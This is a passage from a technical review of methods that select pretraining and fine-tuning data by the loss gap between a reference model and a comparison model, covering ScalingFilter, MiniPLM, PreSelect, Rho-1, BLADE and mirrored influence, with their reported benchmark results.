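### The filter in practice

Li and colleagues started with about 125 billion tokens from five Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2019 and 2023 and already cleaned by a standard pipeline. Each filter kept 70% of the documents. They then trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens from each selection and measured its accuracy on seven language tasks.

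They also measured how varied each selection was. For 10,000 documents, they used a separate model to compute the similarity of every pair, then combined the results into a diversity score. The score is roughly the number of completely different documents that would be as varied as the sample, so it would be 1 if all the documents were the same.

| Filter | Average accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
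| Random choice | 48.18 | 52.50 |
| Middle 70% by perplexity | 50.15 | 50.03 |
| Importance resampling | 50.54 | 56.25 |
| Classifier | 50.65 | 53.99 |
| ScalingFilter | 51.27 | 54.73 |

The classifier distinguishes a sample of good text from ordinary web pages. Importance resampling picks pages so that the selection's word statistics resemble those of a target collection, here OpenWebText. For both methods, the table shows the result from the sample that worked best, which if anything favors them over ScalingFilter.

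The gain of 3.09 points over random choice is substantial, but the comparison with the perplexity filter, which used the larger GPT-2 model alone, matters most for loss gaps. The perplexity filter was the only one that lowered diversity. Adding the smaller model reversed that drop and improved accuracy by 1.12 points. Li and colleagues suspect that most filters raise diversity because they remove machine-generated spam, which is all much alike.

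ScalingFilter's 0.62-point lead over the classifier is less secure. When Li and colleagues doubled the learning rate (the size of each training update), the classifier's score on one task, BoolQ, dropped from 61.4 to 54.8, which alone lowers its average by 0.9 points. ScalingFilter still beat the classifier under all three training settings they tried, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. It was the best filter on five of the seven tasks, but it did worse than random choice on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

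In another test, Li and colleagues did not take the top 70% but drew documents at random, with a probability that rose with the quality factor, at three levels of randomness. The most random version, which one would expect to come closest to the unfiltered result, scored best of the three, at 50.59, and the least random scored worst, at 50.10. All three scored below top-k selection. Differences of half a point between such runs are probably mostly noise.

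The experiment also tests only part of the theory. Keeping 70% of the documents removes those with the lowest gaps, such as cookie notices and random strings, but doesn't show that a document with a gap of 1.5 is better than one with a gap of 0.6. A memorised poem passes this filter but does little damage among so many other documents. If a filter kept only the top few per cent, such texts would make up much more of the data. The result also depends on the pair of models, since accuracy dropped by about a point when Li and colleagues used two models closer in size.

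### The same score from distillation

Gu, Hao Zhou and colleagues (2024) arrived at nearly the same filter in *MiniPLM* while trying to improve knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Let p be the probability that the teacher gives to a text and q the probability that the student gives it. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over texts that the student writes, measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. To lower it, the student should produce texts for which log(p/q) is high. For a text of fixed length, log(p/q) is the number of tokens times the loss gap, with the teacher as reference model and the student as comparison model.

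Following this literally, one would have to generate texts with every student and score them again each time. Gu and colleagues make two shortcuts:

- They select existing texts from a training collection instead of texts that the student wrote. They prove that the highest-scoring texts would be the same in both cases if both collections were infinitely large. With about 100 million passages, as in their experiments, this is better taken as a motivation than as a guarantee.
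- They replace the student by a single tiny model with 104 million parameters. One set of scores then serves for training any number of students.

The teacher was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The candidate pool was 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, and the half with the highest loss gaps was kept. Students of three sizes trained on that half, and others of the same sizes trained on a random 50 billion tokens. A third group trained by ordinary distillation on less text, to keep total computation equal. The figures are average accuracies over nine tasks.

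| Student size | Random text | Ordinary distillation | Highest loss gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 39.9 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| 500 million | 43.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.6 |

The gain over random text is 1.4 to 1.7 points for every size. Two students whose designs and tokenizers differed from those of the scoring models also gained 0.8 and 1.0 points, which suggests the score reflects something about the text and not only about the Qwen models. The diversity score rose from 32.25 to 36.70, which agrees with ScalingFilter's result. But Gu and colleagues compared their selection with random text and distillation methods, not with a perplexity filter or a classifier, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain requires two models.

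A pool of 50 billion tokens was too small to throw much of it away. Students trained on a selected half, quarter or eighth of the pool, repeated until each student had seen the same amount of text. The quarter, repeated about four times, gave the lowest loss on new text, while the students that repeated the eighth about eight times overfitted.

According to Gu and colleagues, easy text has a gap near zero, difficult but valuable text has a high gap, and noise has a negative one. In ScalingFilter, by contrast, noise should have a gap near zero. A negative gap means that the teacher predicts the text worse than a model a seventeenth of its size. This probably happens because the smaller model learned the Pile's quirks from five billion tokens of the Pile itself, while the teacher learned from other data. The score therefore reflects differences in both size and training data, whereas the GPT-2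 pair differs only in size.

A larger teacher wasn't always better. A 200-million-parameter student got better results with a 500-million-parameter teacher than with a 1.8-billion-parameter one. The losses of smaller teachers don't show which difficult text is worth learning. Teachers that are too large, such as one with 4 billion parameters, supposedly have losses so small that the gap is just the smaller model's loss, and selecting text by one model's high loss failed badly on noisy data in the previous section. This second explanation seems incomplete, because the teacher's loss can't reach zero on ordinary text. Even an infinitely large model would have an irreducible loss, which the two Chinchilla fits put at 1.69 and 1.82 per token.

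### Many models and a benchmark instead of two sizes

Size is only a stand-in for ability. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) instead used models' scores on the benchmark that the finished model should do well on, and they used 90 public models rather than two. They computed each model's loss on pages from 9,841 websites. Because the models' tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, they measured loss per byte rather than per token.

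One method ranks 90 models by their loss on each website and compares all 4,005 pairs. If the model with the better benchmark score also has the lower loss, the difference in their ranks counts in the site's favor. Otherwise it counts against the site. With only two models, the score would depend only on the sign of the loss gap, not its size, with the better-scoring model as the reference model. The method uses ranks because raw losses contained outliers that made the estimates unreliable. Ranks also limit the harm from memorisation, since a model that has memorised a whole site can move up the ranking by at most 89 places, however low its loss.

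They then take the highest-scoring sites until they have enough text, and train a small classifier on the chosen and rejected sites to select individual pages. No step requires training a large model.

A high score shows only a correlation. Better models may have a lower loss on a site even if they learned nothing useful from it. Thrush and colleagues address this with a statistical model in which benchmark performance depends on a weighted sum of losses on different sites. If the weights are all positive, training on text in proportion to them minimises the expected benchmark error. Their proof that the rank score recovers the weights assumes that losses on different sites vary independently. That is far from true, since a good model is usually better on nearly every site, so the evidence again has to come from training runs.

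The first set of experiments used models of 160 million parameters to rank seven selection methods on eight benchmarks, where 1 is the best possible average rank. Perplexity correlations averaged 1.75 and random text 3.75. A hand-made classifier did slightly better, at 1.375, but only after its language was also matched to each task. The second set, announced in advance, used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data chosen for average performance on 22 benchmarks. Perplexity correlations beat the hand-made classifier on a raw pool, and the advantage grew with model size, but they brought no benefit on a pool that had already been heavily filtered.

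The narrow spread of the scores was a warning sign of that failure. In the filtered pool, nearly all sites had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.33, so the scores barely distinguished them, while in the raw pool the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. Anyone who scores data by loss gaps could check this spread before starting a training run.

*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PreSelect, which applies the idea to single documents. It uses six Llama 1 and 2 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. A document's score is the share of the 15 possible pairs of models in which the one with the better average over 12 benchmarks also has the lower loss. Because the models are so closely related, their benchmark order probably mostly follows size. PreSelect is therefore more similar to ScalingFilter than it looks, though it compares six models instead of two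 and uses only the sign of each loss gap.

Shum and colleagues scored 900,000 documents and trained a small classifier on roughly 200,000 with the highest scores and about as many with the lowest. They then used it to select a tenth of a 300-billion-token pool that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. The table gives the average accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on seven tasks.

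| Selection | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 28.1 |
| Perplexity correlations, whole sites | 30 billion | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 30 billion | 29.1 |
| Perplexity correlations, single pages | 30 billion | 29.3 |
| DCLM's classifier | 30 billion | 31.2 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4 |
| Random | 300 billion | 31.3 |

Training on 30 billion tokens selected by PreSelect gave better results than training on 300 billion tokens of random text. With 3-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, PreSelect scored 39.5 and DCLM's classifier scored 37.8. PreSelect's advantage looks somewhat larger on the seven tasks than on a wider set of 15. With the billion-parameter model, its gain over random text was 5.3 points on the seven tasks and 3.1 points on the 15.

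The poor result for perplexity correlations fits with what Thrush and colleagues found on filtered data. Shum and colleagues blame the scoring of whole sites, which keeps bad pages from good sites and discards good pages from the rest. PreSelect also uses different models, so the table can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of scoring whole sites. Shum and colleagues do report that their own method failed to beat randomly chosen text in early trials with models from several families. They think the benchmark scores were at fault, because a prompt that suits one family may not suit another, so the ranking reflects the prompt as well as the models' ability.

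Wikipedia's share rose from 0.36% of the pool to 3.12% of the text PreSelect selected. Since the selection is a tenth of the pool, PreSelect must have kept most of Wikipedia's pages. The share from sites with fan fiction and erotic stories rose about sixfold. A human editor would probably not have chosen those, but long stories may well teach a model to follow a text over many pages. Wikipedia's rise is harder to interpret. Wikipedia contains many facts that a larger model can hold and a smaller one can't, but it is also copied so widely across the web that the larger Llama models may simply remember more of it.

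## What does a reference model trained on chosen data show?

A reference model trained on chosen data shows how closely a text resembles that data. Most of the filters in the previous section compared models of different sizes, so developers didn't have to specify what kind of text they wanted. Here the developer specifies it by training the reference model on a sample of target data and comparing it with a model of the general pool. The score's usefulness depends on the sample, since a reference model trained on spam would score text by its resemblance to spam.

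### Cross-entropy difference

The best-known early version is in Moore and Lewis (2010), *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. Their score is a difference in cross-entropy, which is another name for the loss, so it equals the loss gap with the sign reversed. They wanted language models for uses such as machine translation, where there is plenty of general text but little of the kind the system has to produce.

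To justify the score, they imagine that the pool contains a hidden portion that reads just like the target data. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sentence s from the pool belongs to this portion is

P(hidden portion | s) = share × P(s | target) / P(s | pool)

where the share is the fraction of the pool that the hidden portion makes up. Nobody knows the share, but it is the same for every sentence, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A model of the target data estimates P(s | target), and a model of the pool estimates P(s | pool). Their ratio is a density ratio, which says how much more common a text is in one kind of data than in another. Its logarithm is the number of tokens times the loss gap.

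Suppose the hidden portion makes up 2% of the pool and a ten-token sentence has a gap of 0.3 per token. The log ratio is then 3, so the target model gives the sentence about 20 times the probability that the pool model does. This raises the chance that the sentence belongs to the hidden portion from 2% to about 40%. If the gap is zero, the chance stays at 2%.

A forty-token sentence with the same gap has a ratio of about 160,000, which would put the chance far above 100%. With exact probabilities this couldn't happen, because the hidden portion is part of the pool and so the ratio could never exceed 50. A ratio of estimated probabilities has no such limit, and the errors in the estimates add up over a long sentence.

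Moore and Lewis also had trouble with length, but in the opposite direction. Most of their pool was unlike the target data, so a typical log ratio was presumably negative and fell further with every extra token. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the correlation between the log ratio and sentence length was −0.92. Ranking by the log ratio favoured very short sentences and did not do significantly better than random choice. Dividing by length gives the loss gap, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with length. The loss gap works better, although Bayes' rule supports the undivided log ratio.

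If the pool and the target data are the same kind of text, every density ratio is close to 1 and every loss gap is close to zero, so the ranking reflects little except estimation errors.

Moore and Lewis used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the target data and Gigaword, 3.4 billion tokens of news text, as the pool. They trained the pool model on a random sample of Gigaword about as large as the target data, so neither model had the advantage of more text. Both models predicted each token from the three before it. Moore and Lewis scored every sentence in Gigaword, trained new models on the best-scoring part, and measured perplexity on 2,000 later sentences from the Parliament.

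| Training text | Share of Gigaword | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All of Gigaword | 100% | 135 |
| Lowest loss under the target model alone | 36% | 124 |
| Klakow's method | 21% | 111 |
| Highest loss gap | under 7% | 101 |

Klakow's method, from 2000, removes one sentence at a time from the pool and measures how much worse a simple word-frequency model then predicts the target data. For each method, the table shows the cutoff that gave the lowest perplexity on the test sentences, which makes all three methods look slightly better than they should.

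Scoring with the target model alone did worst of the three, probably because it also favours sentences that are easy for any model to predict, like the cookie notice in the first section. The best model was trained on less than a fourteenth of the data but predicted parliamentary speech better than a model trained on the whole pool. It would presumably predict news worse, but Moore and Lewis did not test that. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) describes their score as the standard method for this kind of selection.

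### Finding bad translations

*Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection* (Wang, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) uses the same subtraction to look for translation errors rather than text on a particular subject. In one example, a Chinese question asking where the bus stop is was paired with the English "Where is the bus stop? For bus 81." The last three words have no counterpart in the Chinese. A single model's loss doesn't distinguish the stray "81" from a word that is correct but hard to predict.

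The comparison model is a translation model trained on Paracrawl, about 300 million pairs of English and French sentences from the web, many of them mismatched. The reference model is the same model after a little more training on 5,500 trusted pairs from news articles, with a very low learning rate so that it wouldn't simply memorise them. A high gap means that the extra training on good translations made the sentence pair more probable.

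Finally, they trained a larger model from scratch on Paracrawl. Training started on nearly all the pairs and gradually narrowed to the 20% with the highest gaps. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | News | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl in random order | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| The same, then the 5,500 trusted pairs | 34.0 | 44.7 |
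| Paracrawl, increasingly selected by loss gap | 35.2 | 46.9 |

Selecting data from Paracrawl by the loss gap worked better than training directly on the trusted pairs, so the selected data included useful material that the trusted pairs didn't contain.

The gap seems to pick out more than news, the domain of the trusted pairs, because the gain was much larger on patents than on news. Wang and colleagues also repeated the selection with language models in place of translation models. A language model scores a sentence in one language without its translation, so the score can reflect whether the sentence resembles the trusted text but not whether the two sentences match. For each method, they fine-tuned the noisy model on the fifth of Paracrawl that the method ranked highest. The translation models' fifth gave 34.3 on news and 45.8 on patents. The language models' fifth gave 31.8 and 35.4,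 which is no real improvement on news and a loss on patents.

Human raters also graded 2,000 sentence pairs from a second, cleaner collection. The average grade of the remaining pairs rose as selection by the translation models became stricter, but it didn't rise with stricter selection by the language models.

The gap therefore measures resemblance only in features that the two models can represent, such as subject, vocabulary and style for language models. The gap between two translation models can also reflect whether a translation is accurate. The same method gained less on the second collection, which was cleaner, adding 0.7 points on news and 0.4 on patents.

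### Rho-1 and the four kinds of token

*RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to single tokens. Even useful web pages usually contain some useless text. In one of the paper's examples, a forum thread about a word problem, the solution is mixed in with usernames, post dates and counts of thanks. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole thread.

They first studied how the loss on individual tokens changes during ordinary training. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses, counting a fall of more than 0.2 as improvement and a rise of more than 0.2 as deterioration. They sorted the remaining tokens by whether their final loss was below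 or above average.

| Pattern of the loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout (already learned) | 51% |
| Falling (improving) | 26% |
| Rising (worsening) | 12% |
| High throughout (persistently hard) | 11% |

The shares depend on the 0.2 cutoff, and some tokens that seemed to worsen may only have fluctuated, but only about a quarter of the tokens clearly improved. Lin and colleagues suspect that the tokens that stayed hard are largely unpredictable. Many tokens whose loss jumped up and down came from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and lists of references.

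### How Rho-1 selects tokens

Rho-1 tries to spend training on the tokens that a model can still learn and that matter for the target. It works in these steps:

1. Train a copy of the starting model on chosen text. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues used 0.5 billion tokens, a blend of GPT-written and hand-picked material, and went through it three times. This copy is the reference model, and it doesn't change afterwards.
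2. During the main training, compute the loss gap of each token in a batch, with the model in training as the comparison model. Lin and colleagues call this the excess loss.
3. Rank the tokens and update the model only on the top 60% (for TinyLlama) or 70% (for Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters).

As in RHO-LOSS, the gap changes as the model learns, but here the reference model is trained on deliberately chosen data instead of a random held-out sample. The model being trained still reads skipped tokens, such as usernames, as context for predicting later words, so skipping them saves little computation.

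Lin and colleagues trained both models on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, with and without selection. The table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, where each prompt included a few worked examples ("few-shot" testing).

| Model | Before this training | All tokens | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

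For comparison, DeepSeekMath, a specialised model with seven billion parameters, scored 68.4 after training on 500 billion tokens. The gains from selection are far larger than any in the previous section, but they are uneven. Selection raised TinyLlama's score from 6.4 to 29.8 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only from 23.0 to 24.7 on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

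Lin and colleagues also tried general training on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens of mostly instruction-and-answer data. Results on 15 benchmarks improved by an average of 6.8%, with the largest gains in code and mathematics.

### Less noise, or knowledge of the target?

Lin and colleagues present Rho-1 mainly as a way to skip noisy and useless tokens. But the reference model also contains information about the target. It was trained partly on MetaMath, whose developers rewrote and extended questions from the training sets of two of the nine benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The model in training is never trained on MetaMath itself, but the scores direct its training towards the parts of OpenWebMath that most resemble such questions. It would then get better at word problems even if none of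 the skipped text was noise.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They trained a reference model on OpenWebMath itself, with no chosen data, and used it to select tokens from OpenWebMath. This variant keeps tokens on which the reference model has low loss, low entropy, or both, without computing a gap. The best version kept 60% of the tokens and raised TinyLlama's average on six benchmarks from 21.5 to 24.8, a gain of 3.3 points. The version with chosen data averages 44.1 on the same benchmarks, a gain of more than 22 points. By this comparison, filtering without knowledge of the target accounts for about a seventh of the improvement.

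The 3.3-point gain is probably a little too high, because it comes from the best of 21 settings that Lin and colleagues compared on the benchmarks themselves. Some of the gain is real, since 19 of the 21 settings beat training on all tokens. A better filter might also get more out of the same pool without any target data, because selecting by low loss keeps many tokens that the model already knows.

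Other results also suggest that most of the gain comes from the target:

- The selected tokens were mostly mathematical, and the loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly during training. If those tokens had been pure noise, there would have been little for the model to forget.
- The loss on MetaMath fell much further with selection than without it. Lin and colleagues offer this as evidence that selected tokens help with later tasks, but MetaMath is part of what the reference model learned from, so the result is what one would expect if the scores pass on knowledge of the target.
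- The advantage shrank when both models received target data directly. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned them on 69,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the lead over ordinary training was then 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral, compared with 16.5 and 10.4 before. The tests differed too, since the fine-tuned models could run code, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

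The lead persisted after fine-tuning, even on tasks that the fine-tuning data left out, so the selected training taught something that the 69,000 fine-tuning examples didn't. But the evidence as a whole favours the target explanation, as does a later retest in *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that retest, ordinary training scored 17.21, while Rho-1 scored 27.06 when the target differed from the pool and only 14.49 when it didn't.

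If the method works because it uses knowledge of the target, that is fine for a developer who wants a model that is good at word problems, but it matters to anyone who hopes to use the same method to clean a general collection with no particular target.

A smaller reference model helped much less. When Lin and colleagues used a reference model of TinyLlama's size to select tokens for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average rose only from 43.5 to 44.4. The loss gap then combines two opposing effects. The small model was trained on the target data, but the larger one is better at predicting text in general, including much of the mathematics that the method is supposed to find.

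### Token Cleaning

A fixed reference model can also become outdated. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, address this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example instructions and answers. They selected tokens from the answers in a pool of 50,000 examples from five public datasets.

They first fine-tune the base model on 10,000 especially good examples, chosen with the help of quality ratings from language models, to get the reference model. The untouched base model is the comparison model. In the fixed version, they score the whole pool once and fine-tune the base model on the top 60% of tokens. They rank all tokens in the pool together, so the share kept can range from none of a poor example to nearly all of a good one. Their version of Rho-1 uses the same reference model but keeps the same share of tokens from every example.

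The self-evolving version splits the pool into five parts. The reference model scores one part, trains on the tokens it selected, and then scores the next. The last reference model is the finished model. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Base model | All tokens | Rho-1 | Fixed reference | Self-evolving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 49.87 | 51.46 | 51.98 | 53.00 |
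| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.70 | 58.55 | 58.90 | 59.20 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 54.12 | 53.60 | 55.20 | 55.00 |

Updating the reference model raised the smallest model's score by about a point and the next-smallest model's by 0.3, but slightly lowered Mistral's. About two thirds of the smallest model's total gain over using all tokens came from two of the seven benchmarks, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and TyDiQA (questions in many languages).

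Pang and colleagues describe a "Matthew effect" (the rich get richer), in which the reference model improves where it starts out good and gets worse where it starts out poor, because it trains on the tokens it selects. Over four rounds, the smallest model's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.46 to 51.07, while its MMLU score fell from 57.31 to 56.18. Mindermann and colleagues froze their reference model to avoid a similar danger.

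For the smallest base model, Pang and colleagues also tried a much stronger reference model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. It scored 68.18 on MMLU, against 56.93 for the original reference model. But the model trained on its selection did no better on MMLU than the one trained on the original selection, and did far worse on TyDiQA, scoring 39.17 against 52.60. Llama 3.1 Instruct itself scored only 21.63 on TyDiQA, against 41.20 for the original reference model. A reference model's general ability seems to matter less for selection than how well it fits the data and tasks.

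### ssToken

*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the same model instead of using a separate reference model. It subtracts the current model's loss on a token from the loss of an earlier version, such as the base model before fine-tuning. The current model serves as the reference model, and the earlier version is the comparison model. A high gap means that fine-tuning so far has made the token easier to predict.

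There is no separate target sample, so the pool in effect becomes its own target, and the gap measures resemblance to what the model has already learned from the pool. As in RHO-LOSS, that should suppress random tokens and tokens that the base model already knew. But the gap doesn't distinguish a token that the model hasn't begun to learn from one it will never learn. The older-copy method in reinforcement learning has the same weakness. At the start the two versions of the model are identical, so every gap is zero and the selection is nearly random.

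Partly for this reason, Qin and colleagues add a second score, which measures the attention from each answer token to the instruction (attention is the set of weights a model uses to draw on earlier tokens). The final score is the equal-weight average of this score and the gap, after rescaling. They compared the methods on ten benchmarks.

| Base model | All tokens | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
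|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.35 | 51.65 | 51.87 | 52.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.49 | 59.01 | 59.14 | 59.44 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 59.73 | 58.49 | 58.83 | 60.48 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 64.50 | 64.80 | 64.87 | 65.84 |

Qin and colleagues report these gains over fine-tuning on all tokens as 4.3%, 3.4%, 1.3% and 2.1%, or 0.75 to 2.15 points. TyDiQA accounts for more than half of the gain on the smallest model and about four fifths of it on the smaller Qwen model. Each half of the score beat fine-tuning on all tokens when used alone, and combining them generally worked better than using either one.

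The results for Rho-1 and Token Cleaning are more informative about reference models than ssToken's small lead. Both methods helped on the Llama models, but on Qwen they added at most 0.4 points and in one case made the model worse, although the pool and the method of building the reference model were the same. Qin and colleagues suspect that the best share of tokens to keep varies between model families because the base models had already learned different things. If so, the same examples can be worth selecting for one base model and redundant for another.

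### BLADE

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, keep the target sample but regularly rebuild the reference model around the model in training. They begin from the ideal selection, which is the set of tokens that gives the lowest loss on the target data after a model has trained on them. Finding it directly would take far too many training runs, so they replace it with a single quantity to minimise:

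target loss of w + λ × (training loss of w − training loss of u)

Here u is a model that learns only from the selected tokens, and w is a model that also learns from the target data. Both training losses cover only the selected tokens, and the constant λ limits how far w can move from what it would learn from those tokens alone. The choice of tokens affects only the part in brackets, which is smallest when the selected tokens are those on which u's loss exceeds w's by the most. This difference is the loss gap, with u as the comparison model and w as the reference model. The derivation gives the Rho-1 score a justification it previously lacked, provided the reference model is updated along with the model in training.

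BLADE copies the main model every 1,000 training steps, trains the copy briefly on target data and selected tokens, and uses it as the reference model for the next 1,000 steps. This keeps the reference model slightly ahead of the main model in fitting the target data. The main model never trains on the target data. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges if it scores the whole dataset at every step, but they run a version that scores one batch at a time, which the proof doesn't cover.

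They also show that, with Rho-1's fixed reference model, the gaps fell towards zero and below after about 1,000 steps, when the model in training had learned the basics of the target. The problem is probably that the remaining differences carry little information about the target, rather than that they are negative. Wang and colleagues measured the loss of a much larger model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, on the tokens that each method selected. This loss fell after the first update for BLADE, a sign of cleaner text, but stagnated for Rho-1.

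For the mathematics test, they drew 5 billion tokens from OpenWebMath and used MetaMath and a similar collection as target data. The table gives average accuracy on the nine benchmarks used in the Rho-1 experiments.

| Model | All tokens | Rho-1 | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 16.7 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 33.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 43.7 | 52.5 | 54.4 |

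Rho-1's score for TinyLlama is much lower than the 38.1 that Lin and colleagues reported, but the pool here was a third of the size and part of the original reference data isn't public. BLADE's lead over Rho-1 shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.9 as the models grow. On TinyLlama, BLADE took 494 minutes, Rho-1 took 432, and training on all tokens took 315, so most of BLADE's extra time comes from using a reference model.

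Wang and colleagues also tested general training, using a mixture of web text and mathematics as the pool and a collection of instructions and answers as the target data. TinyLlama averaged 49.71 on eight broad benchmarks after training on all tokens, 50.65 with Rho-1 and 51.88 with BLADE. BLADE's gain of about two points is useful, but it is about a sixth of the 13 points the same model gained when the target was a narrow set of mathematics problems.

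## How does the mirrored influence method turn a loss gap into an estimate of influence?

The mirrored influence method updates a trained model on test data and measures how much the model's loss on each training example changes. This change is a loss gap between two versions of the same model, and the method uses it to estimate how much each training example has already affected the model. BLADE uses a similar gap to choose what a model should learn next.

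### Why influence is expensive to measure

The influence of a training example is how much including it in the training set changes the model's loss on test data. Measuring it directly means training the model twice, with and without the example, and comparing the two test losses. Doing this for a million examples takes a million extra training runs.

Retraining without each example in turn would also give unreliable results. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. According to *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024), this randomness often changes the test loss by more than a single example does, so the ranking of examples differs from run to run. Removing one example at a time can also miss joint effects. If a hundred pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they taught the model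 the fact.

Two well-known shortcuts avoid retraining by using gradients. A gradient lists, for every model parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one lowers the loss on the other. TracIn, a method from 2020, multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and sums the results. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, use only the final model, but they also use the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change.

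Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Both shortcuts are also slow because they need a gradient for every training example. In tests on an image model, Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients took up to 10.9 times as much time and 5.4 times as much memory as a forward pass.

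### Swapping the training and test data

Ko and colleagues compare two quantities. Here L(model, data) is a model's loss on some data, and a "source" is one training example or a group of them.

train-to-test influence = L(model trained on all sources, test data) − L(model trained on all sources except this one, test data)

test-to-train influence = L(model trained on all sources and the test data, this source) − L(model trained on all sources, this source)

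Train-to-test influence is the influence defined above, and it is negative when training on the source lowers the test loss. Test-to-train influence is negative when training on the test data lowers the loss on the source. The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis is that the two are correlated, so sorting sources by either one gives roughly the same order.

Test-to-train influence is a loss gap with its sign reversed, where the comparison model hasn't seen the test data and the reference model has. Suppose the loss on a training page is 2.5 before the model learns some test questions and 2.3 afterwards. The loss gap is 0.2, so the test-to-train influence is −0.2. According to the hypothesis, the page probably helped the model with those questions.

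### Why the two directions should agree

The shortest derivation comes from Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*. Suppose a model takes one small training step on example x. The step moves the parameters against x's gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The effect on another example z is then approximately

fall in loss on z = learning rate × (gradient of x · gradient of z)

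The dot in the brackets is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. For a model with only two parameters and gradients of (2, 1) for x and (1, 3) for z, the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on x lowers the loss on z by 0.05. The dot product is the same in either order, so a step on z lowers the loss on x by the same amount.

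TracIn adds up products of this kind, so swapping the two examples leaves its result unchanged. Influence functions put the inverse of the Hessian between the two gradients:

influence ≈ −(1/n) × (gradient of test example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training example)

Here n is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian. The Hessian and its inverse are symmetric, so swapping the two gradients does not change the result.

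This proves that the two approximations are symmetric, but not that influence itself is. Both approximations hold only for changes to the model small enough that the loss changes almost linearly. For larger changes, the second-order term matters, and it isn't symmetric. After a step on x, this term depends on x's gradient and the curvature of z's loss, while after a step on z it depends on z's gradient and the curvature of x's loss. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover removing or adding whole groups of examples.

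The swap in the derivation of RHO-LOSS was exact for changes of any size, but only for an ideal Bayesian learner, whose final beliefs don't depend on the order of the data.

Jain and colleagues prove that the two directions also agree after many training steps in two special cases: when training converges to a strict minimum, and when the model is linear in its parameters and has a squared-error loss. They consider the second case a reasonable approximation of fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the parameters little.

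### How closely they agree in experiments

Ko and colleagues first tested single examples with logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training is deterministic and gets very close to the best possible solution. They retrained the model to measure each influence and compared the results for the ten test images with the highest loss.

They then tested a small neural network, where random variation between runs would hide the effect of one image. Averaging over enough runs would have taken too much computation, so they made the effects larger. They mislabelled half of the training images and sorted the images into 30 groups whose shares of wrong labels ranged from 0% to 100%. Removing an entirely mislabelled group changes the test loss far more than removing one image. The table shows Pearson correlations between the two influences, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

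| Setting | Handwritten digits | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Groups of images, neural network | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |

The correlations are high, but selecting data depends on how the examples are ranked, and rank correlations for single images were only 0.73 to 0.90. Ko and colleagues attribute the lower rank correlations to the many images with nearly equal influence.

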